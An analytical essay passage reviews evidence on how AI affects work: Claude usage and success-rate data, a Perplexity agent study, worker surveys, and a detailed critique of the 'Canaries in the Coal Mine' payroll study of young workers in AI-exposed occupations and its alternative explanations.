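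The comparison makes the app look somewhat better than it is, because a single API exchange can look like a failure when the job is only unfinished. Claude also judges its own success, although Anthropic checked its judgements against a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts. The most important problem is that users choose what to ask. If they avoid tasks they expect the model to fail, the success rate will overstate what it can do across all work. A better model might not raise the rate, because people would bring it harder tasks.

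Difficulty made less difference to success than length did. Success in the app was 70% for requests that someone without a high-school education could understand and 66% for those at college level. Claude rated 78% of requests about managing everyday life as successful, compared with 61% of those about software. Software is easier to check than life advice, so being easy to check does not by itself produce a high success rate, though the software requests were also harder.

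Experience with Claude seems to help. In the February 2026 data, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same kind of task. They may have learned to write better instructions, in which case how well a task is specified depends partly on who hands it over. But people who got nothing useful from Claude in their first months have presumably stopped using it, which would also raise the success rate among long-term users.

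Anthropic also used success rates to estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could handle, instead of just counting tasks. Data-entry workers scored among the highest. Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, but one of them, reading documents and entering their contents, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists scored lower than a count of tasks would suggest, because Claude covered half of their tasks but not their laboratory work. Anthropic accepts that this measure does not show whether anyone's work has shrunk. Claude probably replaces some manual data entry, but when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving lectures, it is not clear that the teacher spends less time lecturing.

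### Handing over work that nobody has specified

A request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation, but it leaves the model little to decide. Anthropic therefore also rates how much autonomy users give Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the June release, Anthropic reports that autonomy was lowest for calculations, translations and short answers to questions, and highest for apps, websites, games and presentations.

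People are handing over work they have barely described. For the same kind of output, they usually gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single instruction in Claude Code. The difference in autonomy remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same class of model, so the product's design seems to affect how much people delegate.

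This is evidence against the strict claim that someone has to specify a task before a machine can take it over. It is easier to reconcile with the idea that checking matters. Someone who cannot describe the website she wants can still tell whether she likes one when she sees it, though she may not notice that it leaks her customers' data. Anthropic did not measure how easy the outputs were to check, so this remains an interpretation.

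*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, similarly suggests that software is still the most common use of such agents because the work is digital, produces verifiable results, and contains many modular subtasks. These properties come close to three of the four conditions for an encapsulated task. But programmers were also among the first to have these agents, and the people who build them are programmers, so software might have become the most common use even without these properties.

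### The fixed cost of delegating

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026) uses records from Perplexity, a company that sells both a search assistant and an agent called Computer. Search answers questions, and the user does the rest. Computer can run programs, create files and operate other services until the job is done. The study models the choice between them with a simple cost function:

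cost of a task = f + m · s

Here *s* is the number of steps in the task, *m* is the cost of each step, and *f* is a fixed cost of using the tool at all. An agent has a higher *f*, because the user must describe the whole job and review the result, but a lower *m*. The agent is cheaper when the number of steps is greater than

s* = (f of agent − f of assistant) / (m of assistant − m of agent)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant takes 1 minute of the bookkeeper's time to start and 3 minutes a step, while the agent takes 10 minutes to start and half a minute a step. The threshold is 9 / 2.5 = 3.6 steps. A two-step job takes 7 minutes with the assistant and 11 with the agent, while a ten-step job takes 31 and 15.

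The study gives every task the same fixed cost, *f*. In practice *f* would vary, like the handover cost in the task model, and be lowest for well encapsulated tasks. If the bookkeeper took 190 minutes to brief the agent on the disputed bill and check its proposal, the threshold would rise to about 76 steps, far more than a few phone calls involve. The longer a task is, the harder it can be to hand over and still be worth delegating.

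The researchers compared Computer and Search using 10,000 cases in which the same person typed a nearly identical opening request into both. Computer worked on its own for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. The medians were 9 minutes for Computer and 14 seconds for Search. These measured times show that people let the Computer agent carry out long sequences of steps.

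The study's headline saving is much less certain. It reports that a person with Search would need 269 minutes for a task that takes 36 minutes with Computer, but nobody timed people doing the work. The researchers instead assumed how long a person would need for each action the agent performed, such as 5 minutes for a typed command and 15 for writing a new file. If the agent runs thirty small commands, they count two and a half hours of human work, even if a person could have done the job in a spreadsheet in twenty minutes. They also assumed that describing the job and reviewing the result take 10 minutes, whatever the task. There would still be a time saving if their figures for human actions were up to seven times too high, so the saving is probably large on many of these tasks. A language model's estimate of 227 minutes adds little independent support, because it is also a guess about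 work that nobody observed.

The session records bear more directly on encapsulation. Computer stopped to ask the user for something in 38% of its sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. Most often it asked for approval of an action, but in 17% of sessions it asked an open question to clarify the request. So a fair number of these jobs were not self-contained when the user handed them over, and the agent could collect some of the missing information by asking. That makes delegating easier when the agent can tell what is missing, but it would have no particular reason to ask the bookkeeper about an old favour, for example.

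The researchers argue that agents move people towards verifying and extending the work, but the shift is very small. Requests to verify something rose from 9.7% to 10.5% of follow-up messages, and requests to extend the work from 12.5% to 14.2%. Judging by what they wrote next, users were also dissatisfied with Computer less often. But users do not complain about mistakes they have not noticed, and mistakes are easier to miss in a finished report than in a short answer.

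In a separate comparison of different requests from the same users, 71% of requests to Computer were for non-routine work in Autor, Levy and Murnane's sense, compared with 53% of requests to Search. Half of the Computer requests involved creating something new, compared with about a quarter of the Search requests. The selection exaggerates the difference, because the researchers kept only Computer sessions in which the agent had used a tool for carrying out work, such as one that writes files. Still, the 2003 theory would have predicted that people reserve machines for routine tasks, and they clearly no longer do.

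### What workers want to hand over

Usage records cover only people who already use a product. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 1,500 American workers about the tasks in their jobs. The survey covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do each task.

Workers and experts also rated tasks on a *Human Agency Scale*. At level 1 the AI does the task alone, at level 3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at level 5 the AI cannot do the task without the person's constant involvement. The scale is more informative than a choice between automation and augmentation because it distinguishes a person who glances at the result from one who directs every step.

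Workers favoured automating about 46% of the tasks. Their most common reason was that it would free time for more valuable work, and many also said that a task was repetitive or tedious. These reasons differ from the conditions for encapsulation, since a task such as filing expense claims is tedious but not self-contained.

Shao and colleagues sort tasks by comparing workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI can do. Workers wanted to hand over some of the tasks that AI could do and keep others. They also wanted to give up some tasks that AI could not yet do well. On nearly half of all tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The experts made their ratings in early 2025, so AI can now do many of the tasks they considered out of reach, and the number of tasks that AI can do but workers want to keep has probably grown.

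Workers' wishes also matched actual use poorly. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only about 1% of the Claude conversations in Handa and colleagues' data. Many of those workers may have lacked access to a suitable tool or permission to use one.

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely by itself, and linked about 9,700 people's answers to their usage. Those with at least 15 years of experience put the share roughly 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement and awareness of context, and the more experienced were especially likely to mention trust and managing people. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have built up tacit knowledge that is hard for AI to imitate.

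That would support the encapsulation claim, but senior people also do different tasks from beginners, and they may overrate how hard they are to replace. The survey is far from representative. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Experienced workers also expected AI's share of their work to grow over the next year by about as much as beginners did, so they do not seem to think their experience will stop AI from taking on more of their work.

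Workers rarely decide how the time they save is used. If a bookkeeper uses Claude to match invoices, her employer might give her more suppliers to handle or might not replace a colleague who leaves, and Anthropic's usage records would be the same in both cases.

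## Payroll records: the "Canaries in the Coal Mine" study

If an employer does not replace a bookkeeper who leaves, her job disappears from its payroll. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for such changes in the payroll records of millions of American workers. Miners took canaries underground because gas affected the birds before it affected people. In the title, the canaries are workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI could do or speed up much of the work.

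The three economists released the study in August 2025 and have revised it twice, most recently in August 2026. They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which young workers bring from their education, more easily than the tacit knowledge older workers have built up. This is close to the encapsulation claim, and they look for the effects in employment.

### The workers and the exposure groups

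The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. The main sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. A smaller sample goes back to January 2018, which helps show what was happening before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Using the same firms throughout ensures that changes in ADP's client list don't look like changes in employment, but it leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

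Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups, or quintiles, by the β exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues. The least exposed quintile includes cleaners, plumbers and dishwashers, and the middle one includes nurses and truck drivers. The most exposed quintile includes software developers, customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks.

Job titles are missing for about 30% of workers. Where possible, the researchers filled the gap with the title the same worker had in another month. For the youngest workers in the most exposed quintile, employment fell by 12% with the gaps filled in and by 8% without.

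They report six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job losses from AI.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Older workers show no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study.
4. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving.
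5. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.
6. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

ADP supplies the data and helps fund Brynjolfsson's lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the raw records, but they can download results by occupation from the *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab updates every month.

### Where the 19% comes from

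The 19% compares the two most exposed quintiles with the other three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. The shortfall is

1 − (1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Suppose each group started with 100 young workers. By June 2026, the exposed group would have 89 and the other would have 110. The exposed group would be 21 workers, or 19%, smaller than the other.

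About half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations, so exposed occupations did not lose a fifth of their young workers. The gap is evidence of AI's effect only if, without AI, the number of young accountants and programmers would have grown at the same rate as the number of young nurses and plumbers.

About 57% of the young workers were in exposed occupations in 2022, so the two changes nearly cancel out (0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%). Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did fall by about 2%, while that of 35- to 40-year-olds grew by 11%. The youngest group is less than a tenth of the sample, so even large changes within it hardly affect the total. Employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile.

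The researchers also ran a regression for each age group, using the smaller sample that starts in 2018. Each regression compares employment growth in each quintile with growth in the least exposed one. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Exposure quintile | Ages 22–25 | Ages 26–30 | Ages 41–49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | +3.9 | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| Third | −1.3 | +2.5 | +6.5 |
| Fourth | −14.5 | −6.4 | +6.5 |
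| Fifth (most exposed) | −17.9 | −4.8 | +3.1 |

Employment among the youngest workers drops sharply between the third and fourth quintiles of exposure, rather than falling steadily as exposure rises. The third quintile has many nurses, teachers and drivers, while the fourth has many managers, analysts and lawyers. This looks like a division between hands-on and office work, so anything else that has hurt young office workers since 2022 could produce much the same pattern.

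The other exposure scores do not settle this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis with five of them, including the SML scores, and each time employment of the youngest workers fell by 10 to 13% in the most exposed quintile. This agreement is impressive at first sight because some of the indices have little in common, but Epoch AI found that most of them rate managers and professionals as highly exposed.

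### Why the headline figure changed

The first version of the study gave a headline figure of 13%, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised to 16% in the November revision. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 19%, because the researchers changed the method. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year.

The earlier figures came from comparisons within firms. For each age group, the researchers estimated

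log(employment) = firm-and-quintile effect + firm-and-month effect + quintile-and-month effect

The firm-and-month effect removes anything that changes a firm's employment by the same percentage in every exposure quintile. If a bank loses customers and cuts its young tellers and its young cleaners by the same percentage, the cut does not count towards the gap. The gap grows only if the bank cuts the tellers, whose jobs are more exposed, by a larger percentage.

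Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now prefer the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the within-firm result has also weakened. The table shows estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, relative to the least exposed quintile, in log points (a fall of 10 log points is about 9.5%).

| Version and firms included | Fourth quintile | Fifth quintile |
|---|---|---|
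| August 2025, larger employers of young workers | −10.5 | −11.7 |
| August 2026, same rules for including firms | −12.8 | −5.3 (not significant) |
| August 2026, nearly all possible firms | −11.3 | −6.8 |

If the researchers had kept their original method and rules, their estimate for the most exposed workers would have fallen by more than half in a year when the simple gap widened. They disclose this in an appendix and attribute the sensitivity to improvements in how they assign occupations. The estimate for the fourth quintile has held up, so some decline within firms is likely. But the decline is now larger in the fourth quintile than in the more exposed fifth, which is hard to explain if AI is the cause.

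The earlier percentages may also have been slightly too high, because a fall of 11.7 log points is a decline of 11%, not 13%, and the 15 log points reported in November 2025 amount to 14%, not 16%.

### Fewer hires, similar pay

Employment in an age group can shrink because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. To tell these apart, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared at a firm where she had not been the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from a firm. They divided each twelve-month total by the number of workers at the start.

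Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen across ages and exposure levels. The separation rate fell at least as much for exposed young workers as for other young workers, so the difference in employment between the two groups came from hiring, not layoffs. About a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so the group shrinks quickly if firms stop replacing them, even if nobody loses a job.

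It also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people tend to start them at 22 or later, and employment in this age group depends heavily on each year's new hires. A general slowdown in hiring would then reduce the group's employment more in exposed occupations, even if hiring slowed equally in all occupations. The researchers reply that they see a similar gap in occupations that do not require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds. They also find that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to keep their numbers stable, but not hiring of other groups.

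Pay varied much less with exposure to AI than employment did. Among people who stayed with the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure. Employers may be slow to change wages, or AI may be removing both expert and inexpert tasks, and in Autor and Thompson's model these removals have opposite effects on pay. The records also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in many exposed occupations.

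### Automation and complementary use

To separate automation from complementary use, which exposure scores do not do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's "automative" and "augmentative" labels for conversations with Claude. They estimated, for each age group,

change in employment = a + b₁ · automation + b₂ · complementary use + b₃ · overall use + error

Each occupation has a value on each of the three measures, in standard deviations from the average. So b₁ is the difference in employment growth between two occupations that are one standard deviation apart in automation and alike in the other two measures. The table gives b₁ and b₂ in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 10% level or better.

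| Age | Automation, b₁ | Complementary use, b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | +1.0 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | +1.5* |

Among the youngest workers, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth almost 10 points lower, and this association weakens steadily with age. Complementary use was associated with modest employment gains for workers over 40 and had no clear relationship with employment for younger workers. Later releases of the Claude data gave similar results, with −8.4 points for automation among the youngest and gains of 2.4 and 1.4 points for the two oldest groups. The result therefore does not depend on one sample of conversations or one version of the model that labels them.

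This is the study's best evidence for the encapsulation claim. A user who gives Claude an instruction and takes the result has in effect specified a task and handed it over. If firms can do the same with much of the work of junior employees, they have less reason to hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that explanations based on interest rates, education or remote work would not naturally predict that employment falls with automation in particular, and mainly for young workers.

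The measure is rough, though. The average occupation in the lowest automation group accounts for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% in the highest, so the comparison is partly between jobs in which people use AI and jobs in which they hardly use it. The regression controls for overall use, and separate charts that exclude the occupations with the least use look similar, but neither step fully removes the problem.

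Some of the labels are also odd. General maintenance and repair workers rank among the least automative and most augmentative occupations, but few of them probably use Claude much at work. Many of the conversations behind that ranking may come from people asking how to fix something at home. Receptionists and accountants rank among the most automative, so a fall in hiring for clerical and accounting work, whatever its cause, would also produce a negative estimate for automation.

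### Codified and tacit knowledge

The 2026 revision adds indices of the codified and tacit knowledge each occupation requires. The main text and the appendix describe these indices differently. According to the main text, the codified index combines the level of formal education an occupation requires with O*NET items for knowledge learned in class, such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit index combines required work experience and on-the-job training with items such as mechanical knowledge, resolving conflicts and coaching.

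According to the appendix, the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score 7,514 job titles from their descriptions. Each title received one score from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and another for tacit knowledge. The model's instructions explained the distinction with lists of O*NET items sorted into the two categories. The researchers then averaged the scores for each occupation and classified it as high on an index if its score was above the average for all workers, and low otherwise.

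The two indices are separate, so an occupation can be high on both. For a bookkeeper, matching invoices would count towards codified knowledge, because the lists include processing and recording information under that heading. Settling a disputed bill would count towards tacit knowledge, which includes "resolving conflicts and negotiating".

Employment of the youngest workers grew more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge, while employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that need more tacit knowledge. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as new evidence on why young workers are falling behind.

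In a footnote, the researchers qualify these results by comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates. In that comparison, the link between codified knowledge and slower growth for the young was no longer statistically significant, while the link between tacit knowledge and faster growth for experienced workers remained. The codified index partly measures education, so controlling for education was bound to weaken the first link. But we then cannot tell from the data whether young workers are suffering because AI can do what they learned at college or because the market for graduates is poor for some other reason. The tacit result is more robust, although it concerns who is gaining and not which work machines have taken over.

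Even a strong codified result would be only indirect evidence for the encapsulation claim, because a task can use codified knowledge without being encapsulated. The instructions list medicine as codified because students learn it from textbooks, but Acemoglu uses treating a persistent cough as an example of a hard-to-learn task. An encapsulated task can also require little codified knowledge. Typing in receipts is specified, self-contained and easy to check, but it requires almost no formal education, so it adds little to a codified score.

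The two ideas diverge widely in customer support. The lists classify customer service as tacit because people learn it by practice, but in the earlier field experiment, an AI assistant learned part of that skill from past chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found falling employment among young workers in customer service, among other occupations. Support work was probably suitable for AI because firms had recorded the work and its results, and neither index measures whether such records exist.

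The indices also describe whole occupations, although the theory is partly about differences between people in the same occupation. A junior and a senior accountant get the same two scores. Testing whether AI takes over the junior's work because that work is easier to hand over would require records of which tasks each of them does, but payrolls contain only job titles.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have changed their account of those tasks. In the 2025 version, they suggested that AI was automating the "codifiable, checkable tasks" of entry-level staff while complementing the "process-intensive" tasks of experienced staff. In the 2026 version, they describe the entry-level tasks as the "process-intensive" ones. They offer both accounts as possibilities, not findings, but the change shows how little can be learned from the data about which tasks firms have stopped hiring juniors to do. In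 the 2025 version, they also mention that firms may have too little incentive to train juniors who could leave for another employer, an explanation that does not require any difference in tasks.

### What else could explain the gap

Conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT, as Frank and colleagues pointed out in a 2026 paper. The ADP records show this too. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and mid-2020, when office staff could work from home and many others could not. It has since fallen by about 30 points.

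Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the decline only reversed the pandemic boom. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back to about their earlier position, but they then fell by another 17 points. This is a good argument that the pandemic boom is not the whole explanation, since a simple reversal would have stopped there. But the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. By these rounded figures, it averaged nearly half a point a month before November 2022 and about 0.4 points a month afterwards. This pattern is consistent with a pandemic reversal followed by an effect of AI, or with a single slow cause that began in 2020.

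Higher interest rates are another possible explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper from the US think tank EIG, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet question whether AI is to blame for the decline in entry-level jobs. At their suggestion, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added a measure of how strongly each occupation's employment reacts to interest rates. The estimated gap for the youngest workers hardly changed, from −17.9 to −17.8 points. Occupations that react strongly to rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that rates don't explain well why the decline falls so heavily on entry-level hiring.

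This reply is fairly convincing, but the measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects how rates affect industries that produce goods. The researchers acknowledge that it may miss, for instance, the effect of the 2022 rate increases on software firms. Two other results support the reply. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, and it hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations (−19.0 points, against −19.3 for all occupations in the larger sample) or technology firms (−16.6).

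Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work instead. Juniors learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure no longer predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires once they controlled for remote work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on the ADP data and got the opposite result. With both factors included, one standard deviation more AI exposure was associated with a junior share 1.5 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2019, while remote work had no negative effect. But about 0.6 points of that difference already existed in 2022, so less than a point arose after ChatGPT. The two teams also define juniors differently, one by the seniority of the role and the other by age. Nobody has yet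 shown which data set gives the better answer. There is some support for Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding in jobs that people cannot easily do from home, because young workers in the more exposed of these jobs, such as bank tellers and file clerks, also saw slower employment growth.

Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the results most. The gap for the most exposed young workers shrinks from −0.18 to −0.09, and the smaller estimate is only marginally significant. In the larger sample, the gap shrinks from −0.19 to −0.06. When the researchers control for education, interest rates and remote work together, the main estimate is −0.08, with a margin of error from about −0.19 to +0.03.

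They argue that education may be the route by which AI affects employment, since AI is good at the codified knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education would remove part of the effect they want to measure, and −0.18 would be the better estimate. If graduates have suffered for other reasons, such as what they missed during the pandemic, −0.09 would be better. The data are not sufficient to tell which explanation is right, partly because the least exposed quintile contains no occupation in which more than 35% of workers have a degree, which leaves little overlap in education with more exposed occupations.

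The results are mixed when the two kinds of occupation are considered separately. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, employment of the youngest workers fell overall, and exposure made little difference. Where fewer than 30% are graduates, employment of the youngest fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poor schooling for graduates cannot explain the pattern in this second group. The encapsulation claim would predict it if the exposed jobs in the group are mostly clerical, with many short tasks that are easy to check.

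### Do national surveys agree?

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average, and their workers are more often in exposed occupations. Their total employment grew by 6.3%, about twice the national rate, probably because the sample includes only firms that survived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with government surveys.

The Current Population Survey is too small for this purpose, because it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. The American Community Survey is much larger, but ends in 2024. The table compares, in percentage points, how employment of 22- to 25-year-olds changed between 2022 and 2024 in the most and least exposed quintiles.

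| Sector | ADP | American Community Survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13.2 | −1.9 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap is about a seventh of the gap in the ADP sample and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the difference may arise because the Census Bureau revised how it weights the survey's respondents. Without weights, the national gap is −4.2, still less than a third of the ADP figure. Applying the 19% to the whole country would therefore be a mistake.

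The close match between the two independent sources in professional, information and financial services is more informative. Both show a large relative decline for young workers in exposed jobs, so the decline in those industries is probably real. According to the survey, exposed jobs for young people in schools, hospitals and government grew over the same period. We would not expect this difference if AI had made this work unnecessary everywhere, although public employers may have been slower to adopt AI.

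Young workers may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites research by Bena, Bian and Giannetti that found about 20% more start-ups in industries with more exposed tasks. But in official data up to early 2026, new workplaces in more exposed industries had not added more jobs than those in comparable industries, so there is little sign yet that start-ups have absorbed many of the missing young workers. Existing workplaces in exposed industries had not lost more jobs either. This agrees with the first of the six facts and does not contradict the second, because the data do not separate workers by age.

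### Other studies of employment

Several other teams have found similar declines. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found in American résumés and job postings that fewer people were entering junior roles. Tucker, in a Census Bureau working paper, found broadly the same pattern by age and industry in government records, and found that interest rates played only a limited role. These records cover far more employers than ADP's sample, which partly addresses the concern about the makeup of that sample, but they don't list workers' occupations. A study of California unemployment claims by Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, whereas the ADP records show only reduced hiring.

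The best-known contrary result comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI had hardly affected the earnings or hours of entry-level workers. A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, helps explain how that could be true even if AI reduces hiring at some firms. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) used a government survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, and followed their payrolls month by month. They estimated the path each firm's employment was on before it adopted AI, then measured how far employment later departed from that path.

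By late 2025, employment at the firms that used AI was about 11% below its earlier path, relative to similar firms that did not. The shortfall was about 25% in exposed occupations and 7% in others, and it was larger among young graduates. As in the ADP records, the firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages did not respond. The whole decline in total employment came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers. Larger firms that adopted AI moved staff from exposed to less exposed occupations without shrinking.

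This design improves on the American study by identifying which firms use AI. ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could only compare states, and they found the sharpest declines in the states that use Claude most. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference, since a firm that plans to stay small may adopt AI for that reason. They also found that adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the link between an industry's exposure and its falling employment. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that are shrinking, whether or not they use AI. A decline measured by exposure alone, like the 19%, could likewise have causes other than AI.

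The latest American evidence on graduates shows no sudden deterioration in employment. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. The rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader measure had not risen significantly either.

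This is reassuring about unemployment, but it is a weak test of the Canaries result. Fairlie and Wu used the same monthly survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider too small for detailed comparisons. Also, a graduate who can't get an accounting job and takes a restaurant job instead counts as employed. She would still be missing from an exposed occupation, and her new job would widen the gap by adding to employment in a less exposed one.

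None of these studies observes an employer deciding whether to give a particular task to AI or to a junior. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) comes closer by asking managers whether they would use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee. They were less willing to do so for more complex tasks, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. This fits the encapsulation claim if complex tasks are harder to specify and check, but some complex tasks are easy to check, such as writing a proof that a computer can verify. The managers were also predicting their own behavior, and a manager who would never replace a junior with AI may still not fill the post when the junior leaves.
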